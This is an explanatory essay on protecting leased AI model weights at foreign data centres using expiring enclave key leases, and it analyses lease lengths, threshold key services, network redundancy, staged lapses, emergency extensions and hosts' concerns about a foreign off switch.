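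The developer can also make restarts faster instead of lengthening the lease. Corner and Noble (2002), in *Zero-Interaction Authentication*, did this for a laptop that locks itself when a small radio token worn by its owner goes out of range. When it locks, the laptop has to protect the readable files in its memory. Erasing them would be quickest, but the laptop would then have to reread them all from disk when the owner returned. Corner and Noble encrypted them in place instead, which took up to five seconds, and the laptop could restore them in just over six. For a leased model, faster storage or an encrypted copy on each server would also shorten restarts.

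### When one extra hour does most of the harm

The cost formula assumes that every hour with a working model does the same harm. This is reasonable if the host uses the model at a steady rate. But a host with a prepared list of questions might get most of what it wanted in the first hour. Later hours would then do less harm, and the developer could allow a longer lease than the formula gives.

Stealing the weights is different because an attack on the hardware may need a minimum time. Suppose the attack takes 24 hours with a running enclave, and a successful theft costs the developer $500 million. If every seizure led to such an attack, a 1% annual chance of seizure means that extending the time before the wipe from 23 to 25 hours would add $5 million a year in expected losses. The site's outages would cost only $600,000 a year even if every minute of every outage stopped the service, so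 reducing downtime could not justify crossing the 24-hour threshold.

Corner and Noble designed their system around a threshold of this type. The laptop must detect that the token is gone and secure itself in less time than a thief needs to take the laptop and read its memory. They put the upper limit at tens of seconds. The laptop checks for the token every second and treats the owner as absent after three unanswered messages.

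For a lease, the equivalent rule is

T + g + wiping time < shortest attack time

The grace period counts here even if the enclave has stopped answering questions, because the weights are still in memory.

The rule is hard to apply to a data center. A six-hour lease might stop some side-channel attacks, but Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the fastest take only minutes, and no lease long enough to survive a normal outage would stop those. The rule also applies only after the link goes down or the developer refuses a renewal. If an attack doesn't interrupt the heartbeats, the host can take as many weeks as it needs.

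### War

The formula treats outages and seizures as independent, but in a war both become more likely. If fighting raises the chance of a seizure tenfold, the ratio rises from 1/30 to 1/3 and the best exponential lease drops to 2.2 hours. If outages also become four times as frequent and average eight hours, the ratio is 1/12 and the best lease is almost 20 hours. A war could therefore justify a much shorter or much longer lease, depending on which risk grows faster.

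The calculation changes again if the same event causes both the outage and the seizure. Shelling that cuts a cable may come just before soldiers reach the building. Suppose one in ten wartime outages longer than six hours involves a seizure. Each further hour of service then has an expected harm of 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000, and an expected benefit of 0.9 × $50,000, or $45,000. The lease should already have ended, even if the outage is likely to last days. The one-in-ten figure is also invented, and data center seizures are too rare for a developer to estimate it well.

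The lease length can change at each renewal. The home key service signs the terms every time, so it can grant six hours in peacetime and two hours when troops are moving toward the site. The developer has to shorten the lease before the link fails, because the enclave follows the last terms it received.

### Outages on purpose

A hostile host can also cause outages to make the formula give a longer lease. Suppose the site's real faults follow the exponential distribution and the best lease is 6.8 hours. The host disconnects the link for 12 hours twice a year and blames a contractor. If the developer counts these outages, the estimated benefit of each extra hour up to 12 increases, and the formula gives a 12-hour lease. Any later theft would then give the host over five more hours with a working model. The developer should base its estimates only on outages that independent network measurements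 confirm.

A short lease makes sabotage easier for outsiders, though it gives the host no new power to stop the service. Corner and Noble acknowledge that anyone who jams their token's radio signal can lock the owner out of the laptop. If a lease lasted ten minutes, an attacker could take down every site by flooding the home key service with traffic for ten minutes. With a six-hour lease and frequent heartbeats, the attacker would have to keep the key service unreachable for almost six hours.

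### Minutes, hours, days or weeks

The table applies the illustrative costs to four lease lengths, assuming six outages a year, very frequent heartbeats and no restart cost. The token figures also assume that a seized site runs at 50,000 tokens a second until the lease expires.

| Lease | Tokens from a seized site | Yearly downtime, exponential | Yearly downtime, Lomax | Yearly cost, exponential | Yearly cost, Lomax |
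|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 million | 11 hours | 11 hours | $554,000 | $556,000 |
| 6 hours | 1.1 billion | 36 minutes | 3 hours | $90,000 | $210,000 |
| 3 days | 13 billion | Almost none | 19 minutes | $720,000 | $736,000 |
| 2 weeks | 60 billion | Almost none | 4 minutes | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |

With a ten-minute lease, customers lose service for 11 of the 12 hours that the link is down each year. Reloading the weights adds to the lost time, and on a slow storage link it could take longer than the outage. The formula would favor a ten-minute lease only if an hour of misuse did more than $25 million of harm. A developer that expected that much harm might reasonably decide not to put the model in that building.

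A lease of several hours is the cheapest of the four under both distributions. It covers most brief faults and many failures of the key service's cloud, but not the longest ones.

A three-day lease would keep a site running through a national shutdown like Afghanistan's in 2025. It is the best choice under the Lomax distribution if an hour of misuse does about $22,000 of harm, less than half the cost of an hour of downtime. It might suit an older model at a remote site with one unreliable link.

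Two weeks is the best choice only if misuse costs about $1,000 an hour, a fiftieth of the cost of downtime. A developer who would lose so little from misuse would hardly need a lease. A lease that long would mainly ensure that a forgotten or abandoned site eventually stopped working.

### What other fields chose

Other expiring permissions last from seconds to months, depending on how quickly someone could misuse them and how long a failed renewal takes to fix.

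| System | Permission lasts | Renewal | After a missed renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Interaction Authentication | While the token answers | Check every second | Files encrypted within about five seconds |
| Chubby | 12 seconds, or up to about 60 under heavy load | Shortly before expiry | 45 seconds of grace |
| Keypad | 100 seconds | At expiry, if the file is in use | Laptop erases the key |
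| Short-lived web certificates | 160 hours | Every two to three days | Browsers reject the certificate |
| Standard Let's Encrypt certificates | 90 days | Before expiry | Browsers reject the certificate |

Chubby's leases are short because its clients are usually in the same data center as its servers, and a replacement server normally takes over within seconds. To save traffic, the server sends the renewal only when a lease has almost run out. R is therefore almost as long as T, and a client may have hardly any time left when the server fails. The 45-second grace period makes up for this. In one typical installation, the last replacement had taken 14 seconds, which was longer than the lease.

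During the grace period, a Chubby client stops using its cached data and blocks its application's requests. If the server comes back in time, the client continues as before, which avoids a slow restart. An enclave could similarly use a long grace period, keeping the weights loaded but serving no requests. However, Chubby runs inside a single company, and its design doesn't have to protect against someone opening the server during the wait.

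Geambasu and colleagues chose Keypad's 100-second key lifetime after timing a large programming job over a simulated 3G network. The job took 79.4 minutes with one-second keys and 9.2 minutes with 100-second keys, and longer lifetimes brought almost no further benefit. Under the settings they chose, an average of 38 keys were in memory at any time, so a shorter lifetime would have left fewer files exposed. Shortening a model's lease brings no comparable benefit, because a single key opens all of its weights.

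Keypad blocks access to files during a network outage. Geambasu and colleagues argue that people with highly sensitive files would rather lose access than risk someone reading them without a record. For travelers, they added a paired phone that stores recently used keys and logs their use until the network returns. If a thief takes both devices, the owner has to treat more files as exposed, and the host of a leased site would have both from the start.

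Web certificates are the closest match in length. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right website. A thief who steals the website's private key can impersonate the site. The issuer can revoke the certificate, but McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable, so the stolen key may remain useful until the certificate expires. The wait can be 90 days with a standard certificate from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, but is less than a week with its 160-hour option. The expiry of a key lease limits the damage in the same way when a host drops a developer's order to wipe the key.

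*We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, from ISRG, the organization that runs Let's Encrypt, recommends renewing six-day certificates every two to three days. By the tolerance formula, a website can then go between 88 and 112 hours without a renewal, long enough for its staff to return from a weekend and repair a broken renewal program. Visitors' browsers enforce the expiry date, so a thief can't extend it by tampering with the web server. The machine that enforces a leased model's expiry is in the thief's building, where the thief can try to tamper with it.

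Let's Encrypt based its 90-day default more on how website owners renew certificates than on the risk of stolen keys. It wanted a period short enough to encourage owners to automate their renewals but long enough for them to renew by hand, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Automation is now much more common, so Let's Encrypt will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that starts in March 2029. Its six-day certificates are still optional because, as McPherrin explains, not every website has fully automated its renewals. A developer could introduce leases at a new site in the same gradual way, starting with leases of a day or more while it finds the faults in its renewal system and moving to a few hours once renewals work reliably. It should keep its most dangerous models away from the site until then.

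## Keeping renewals alive during an outage

A developer can often get the uptime of a long lease from a short one by making renewals less likely to fail and by limiting the damage when they do. Some of these measures don't reduce security, but others effectively lengthen the lease.

### Splitting the key service

A key service that runs in only one building fails when that building has an outage. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025), which presents a framework for confidential software that no single company controls, describes two ways to spread a key service over several machines. The first gives every machine a full copy of the master key, so the service keeps running as long as one machine does, but a thief who breaks into any one of them can get the key. The second splits the key so that any k of n machines can rebuild it together, while the pieces held by k − 1 machines reveal nothing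 about it.

The split uses Shamir's secret sharing. With k = 3, the developer hides the secret s in a random curve

f(x) = s + a·x + b·x²

and gives f(1) to the first site, f(2) to the second, and so on. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, which is f(0). Two points fit some curve for every possible s, so they reveal nothing.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) combines this with attestation. The system reruns disputed answers from an AI model inside enclaves, and the key that decrypts customers' prompts is stored only as shares on separate servers. To get the key, an enclave sends its hardware evidence to the servers. Each server independently checks that the evidence is recent and the software is approved, then sends its share over an encrypted connection. The enclave assembles the key in memory, uses it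 and wipes it.

A lease could use the same exchange to load the weights. Renewals are simpler because a signed permission contains no secret, so each of five sites can sign its own and the enclave accepts any three. If the enclave hashes the nonces from all five sites into one digest, the hardware has to sign only one set of reports per heartbeat. For a site with 5,000 servers that renews hourly, sending the reports to all five signing sites raises traffic from 1.1 to about 5.6 Mbit/s.

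Requiring three of five sites also helps detect duplicates, because any two groups of three have a site in common. If a host copied an enclave and sent each copy's renewal requests to a different group of three, at least one site would receive the same lease number twice and could reject the second request. Under a two-of-five rule, the host could send the requests to separate pairs of sites and get renewals for both copies.

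Refusing a renewal takes three sites as well. If the developer tells only two sites to stop, the other three can go on renewing the lease. A hostile host might exploit this during a network fault by finding three sites that haven't received notice of a seizure. To prevent that, each site could stop signing after an hour without contact with the developer, though this would reduce availability.

### Five sites that fail separately, and five that don't

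Suppose each key site is down 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent. A three-of-five service is down when at least three sites are:

10·(0.01)³·(0.99)² + 5·(0.01)⁴·(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

That is about 5 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for a single site.

Splitting a key can also reduce availability. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the messaging app Signal spreads its users' backup keys over three clouds with three types of enclave, so that an attacker would have to break all three. But a user recovering a key also needs all three to be working. If each were up 99 percent of the time and they failed independently, there would be about 260 hours a year when at least one was down. Signal puts secrecy before availability, and its users rarely need to recover a key, whereas a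 leased model needs a renewal every couple of hours.

Real key sites share components. In the table, each site still fails on its own 1 percent of the time, and any shared component also fails 0.1 percent of the time.

| Key service | Expected downtime a year |
|---|---|
| One site | 88 hours |
| Any three of five, nothing shared | 5 minutes |
| Any three of five, two in the same cloud | 21 minutes |
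| Any three of five, three in the same cloud | 8.8 hours |
| Any three of five, all using one identity provider | 8.8 hours |

Placing a third site in the same cloud increases the downtime about 25-fold, because one failure can then take out a majority.

An identity provider, which checks who is logging in, is easy to overlook. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the October 2025 failure in Virginia stopped some customers from signing in to the AWS management console in other regions. Customers who used one common type of login couldn't run queries on Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, in any region, because a defect made Redshift use the identity system in Virginia.

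A design can also look more distributed than it is. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, many independent validators collect attestation reports from the machines but forward them to a key broker for verification, so adding validators would not help if that broker failed.

Lapses depend more on how long each outage lasts than on total downtime. If a single site's 88 hours of downtime came as hundreds of short faults, a six-hour lease with frequent heartbeats would outlast every one. A threshold service mainly protects against rare, long failures, so the developer should look hardest for shared components that could take half a day to repair.

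### Separate routes out of the building

The enclave also needs a route to the key sites. Buying capacity from several cable companies may not provide a second route, because one accident could damage several cables on the same path. The Maritime Executive reports that the five older cables through the Strait of Hormuz lie close together on one seabed path because permits favored Omani waters.

Overland fiber avoids the strait. In Capacity Media's *Future-proofing high-speed connectivity in the Gulf*, Brendan Press of the network operator GBI says three of the largest cloud companies use GBI's route through Iraq to Turkey. Qatar's Ooredoo plans to spend more than $500 million on fiber from Oman through Iraq and Turkey, according to Semafor's *Qatar plans new data cable corridor to EU* (2025). Azhari (2026) reports on WorldLink, a $700 million project to run cable under the Gulf from the United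 Arab Emirates to Iraq and then overland to the Turkish border.

All three routes cross Iraq, whose government has repeatedly turned off the internet during school exams, so a site that bought capacity on two of them might lose both at once. A route through Syria would be a better complement to any of the three, though it has obvious risks of its own. Steptoe's *Iran War Threatens Strait of Hormuz Subsea Internet Cables* puts the cost of a Saudi project to revive one at $800 million. A developer also should not count on a cable before it is working. In March 2026, Alcatel Submarine Networks suspended its work on the Gulf extension of the 2Africa cable when most of it was already on the seabed but the last five kilometers to the beach were unfinished.

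Satellite is the obvious backup because heartbeats are so small, but the satellite service may depend on the same companies as the cables. GBI has supplied ground equipment for Starlink's service on Qatar Airways planes, and Maccioni lists GBI's cable among those that pass through Hormuz. A site could therefore buy undersea, overland and satellite connections and still depend on one company's equipment for all of them.

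The developer should send some ordinary heartbeats, perhaps one in ten, over the backup route to check that it works before an emergency. A backup route adds almost nothing to the exposure because it doesn't lengthen the lease. However, it protects only against accidents and outsiders, because every route starts in the host's building and the host can disconnect any of them, including a satellite dish.

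### When every server returns at once

AWS uses leases to manage its own servers, and those leases prolonged its October 2025 outage. A management system holds a lease on each server and renews it every few minutes. When the database it depends on failed, renewals stopped and the leases gradually ran out. The database recovered at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, and the management system tried to set up new leases across the whole region. There were so many that its attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse". At 4:14, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system. All the servers had leases again by 5:28, about three hours after the database recovered.

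Jitter, a random offset in each machine's schedule, makes such surges less likely. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends it for all periodic work and for retries. Starting the machines at different times isn't enough. Brooker (2015) describes a simulation by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which systems that started unsynchronized became synchronized on their own, until added randomness broke the synchronization.

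For a lease, the offset should only move a heartbeat earlier. With a two-hour interval, each enclave might renew between 1 hour 40 minutes and 2 hours after its last successful renewal. If the offset could also delay a heartbeat by 20 minutes, a six-hour lease would be guaranteed to survive an outage of only 3 hours 40 minutes, instead of 4 hours.

After a failed heartbeat, the enclave should retry with short test messages, waiting longer after each attempt, up to a maximum. The maximum has to be short compared with the lease. If it were 30 minutes, an enclave with 20 minutes left on its lease could lapse while waiting to retry, even though the link was back. With a maximum of five minutes, 5,000 enclaves would send about 17 test messages a second. Once the tests succeed, the enclaves can spread their full heartbeats over ten minutes so that they fit on a satellite link. The home key service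 can use its lease records to serve the enclaves closest to expiry first.

Only one layer of the software should retry. If each of five layers makes three attempts, one request can become 243.

Jitter doesn't change T, so it doesn't weaken security. It also spreads out the expiry times. If 20 servers renew every two hours at evenly spaced times and the link fails, they lapse about six minutes apart, between four and six hours after the failure. With ten-minute heartbeats, which are better for surviving outages, all 20 lapse within ten minutes of one another. A developer who wants them to lapse more gradually then has to give them different lease lengths.

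| Lease lengths, five servers each | Running after 3½ hours | After 5½ hours | After 6½ hours | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 and 6 hours | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6 hours |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours | 15 | 5 | 0 | 6 hours |
| 3, 5, 7 and 9 hours | 15 | 10 | 10 | 9 hours |

The figures assume a last heartbeat just before the outage and no grace period. The second schedule gives customers an early warning and time to move their work elsewhere, but it loses capacity in outages that a uniform lease would have fully covered. The third has the same average as the uniform lease, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights and has nine hours to get it.

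### A lapse in stages

The developer can also reduce what each server does as the silence continues. A six-hour lease with two-hour heartbeats could work like this, at a site that normally handles 50,000 tokens a second:

| Time since the last accepted heartbeat | What the enclave does | Most tokens it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 hours | Full service | 360 million |
| 2 to 4 hours | Full service, no new loads | 360 million |
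| 4 to 6 hours | A tenth of the usual rate | 36 million |
| 6 hours | Stops and wipes everything | None |

"No new loads" means that the enclave can't load the model onto more GPUs or reload it after a fault. It can therefore wipe the weight key at the two-hour mark, so a thief who arrives later finds only the weights, which are much larger than the key. However, a failed GPU stays out of service until the link returns. AWS's servers went through a similar stage by accident, when virtual machines that were already running carried on without a lease but AWS would not start new ones on those servers.

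With the stages, a hostile host could get at most 756 million tokens from the model, down from 1.08 billion. The stages do not reduce the time available for an attack on the hardware, because the weights stay exposed in memory for all six hours before the wipe.

This makes it risky to add a reduced stage after the normal lease, so any reduced stage should fall within the lease's existing length. Adding six hours at a tenth of the usual rate to a six-hour lease would increase the tokens by 10 percent but double the time available for extracting the weights.

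Switching to a less sensitive model avoids part of this problem. At six hours, the enclave wipes the main model, checks that the GPUs are clear, and loads a smaller model with its own three-day lease. The cost model for lease length supports a longer lease when misuse of the model would do less harm. The smaller model's key has to be at the site before the link fails, so the developer should treat that model as exposed for the full three days. This suits customers who, during an outage, need basic translation or document search more than they need the best available answers.

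### Emergency extensions

Sometimes the developer will have good evidence that an outage is innocent, such as a cable operator's fault report, but no data link to the enclave. An emergency extension, which is a signed permission that adds a fixed time to a lease, could cover such cases. To prevent one employee from granting an extension alone, the measured program could contain five people's public keys and require signatures from any three of them.

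Dstack uses a similar rule for software updates. Designated people, such as core developers and security auditors, must sign before the key service gives an application's secrets to a new version, and a public blockchain records each signature. An enclave that is cut off can't follow those records online as the key service does, so it would have to check the signatures itself.

Issuing an extension during the outage is safer. Staff at the site could read out the enclave's lease number and a fresh random number over a satellite phone, and three people abroad could sign them. A common digital signature is 64 bytes, so three come to fewer than 300 typed characters. The signers wouldn't get new hardware evidence, which is too long to dictate, so they would rely on the last heartbeat and their own judgment of the caller.

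If the phones might fail too, the developer would have to issue extensions in advance and leave them with people near the site. The host's government could force three of those people to cooperate as easily as it could seize the building. A host could also stockpile extensions by requesting them during fake outages. Ten unused six-hour extensions would add up to two and a half days.

Tying each extension to one lease number prevents the stockpile, because the next accepted heartbeat cancels it. The home key service then has to issue a replacement with every renewal, and one usable set is always at the site. If a host can obtain m extensions of length E, the longest exposure after a refusal is

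T + m·E + g

A lease of T = 6 hours, one six-hour extension and a half-hour grace period add up to 12.5 hours. A developer who leaves an extension where the host can get it has in effect granted a 12-hour lease.

The enclave must also remember which extensions it has used. Connell and colleagues assume that someone with physical access to a server can replace pages of an enclave's memory with older ones. Restoring a page from before an extension was used might make that extension usable again. They defend against this by keeping copies on several servers and tolerating tampering with a few of them. That wouldn't be enough at a leased site, where the host could tamper with every server.

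### An off switch held abroad

These measures all assume that the developer wants the model to keep running, but the host also has to consider what happens if the developer wants it to stop. If a hospital or ministry depends on the model, a lease means that someone in another country can shut it off. A mistaken firmware rule or a new export ban would cut off service just as a seizure would.

NVIDIA's August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes a similar objection to remote controls in chips, arguing that a kill switch is a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government access through stored keys and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also compares a kill switch to a car dealer being able to brake a car remotely after selling it.

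NVIDIA had a commercial reason to publish this post. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned the company the week before over possible "tracking and positioning" features in its H20 chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public.

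Part of the objection doesn't apply to key leases. The host can read the enclave's code and agree to the lease in a contract, so nothing about it has to be secret, and a lapse stops one model while leaving the chips free for others. NVIDIA also accepts optional software that can disable a device, such as a phone's remote wipe, but only if the user controls it, and here the developer has control. In the car analogy, a leased model is closer to a rental than a purchase, but a driver would still object if the rental company could stop the engine on the highway. The concern about a single point of failure applies fully, since anyone who took over the home key service could shut down every site.

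A threshold service run entirely by the developer, even across five sites, protects customers from faults but not from a decision by the developer to stop renewals.

A notice period would address this more directly. The developer could promise 30 days' warning before refusing a renewal for commercial or political reasons, with exceptions for a seizure or a serious security flaw. If the promise is only in the contract, the developer can break it, or its government can order it to. If the enclave's program enforces the promise, the enclave must be allowed to run for 30 days without a renewal, which raises the exposure from six hours to 720. The program also cannot reliably detect a seizure in order to apply the exception.

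Joint control would give the customer's side a say in renewals. Suppose the developer runs two of five renewal sites, the customer's government runs two, and a neutral organization runs the fifth. If any three sites can renew the lease, neither side can keep the model running or shut it down alone. After a seizure, the developer could block renewal only if the neutral site also refused, and that site would have to decide within hours. The developer should share only the power to renew, not the weight key, because otherwise three sites could together decrypt the model.

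Finding the neutral party may be the hardest part. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) ask how a developer can persuade an organization it doesn't control to run part of its system. Signal ran all three parts itself, in different companies' clouds, because reliable and trustworthy partners were difficult and expensive to find. That arrangement wouldn't satisfy a host that distrusts the developer.

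Published lapse rules are the easiest concession. The developer would list the grounds for refusing a renewal, state how long each stage lasts and record every refusal. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) presents a key service that goes further. Users' devices require both its software and its access policy to appear in a public log, so the operator can't quietly apply different rules to different users. A host could ask for the same protection. But the developer would lose some freedom to act on confidential warnings or on dangers the rules don't mention, and an attacker could study the rules to avoid triggering a refusal.

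Even with all these concessions, customers could lose access to the leased model. For essential work, they need a second model that they can run without the developer's permission, on the same servers if necessary. It may be less capable, but it doesn't weaken the developer's security, and it keeps working if the lease lapses for any reason.
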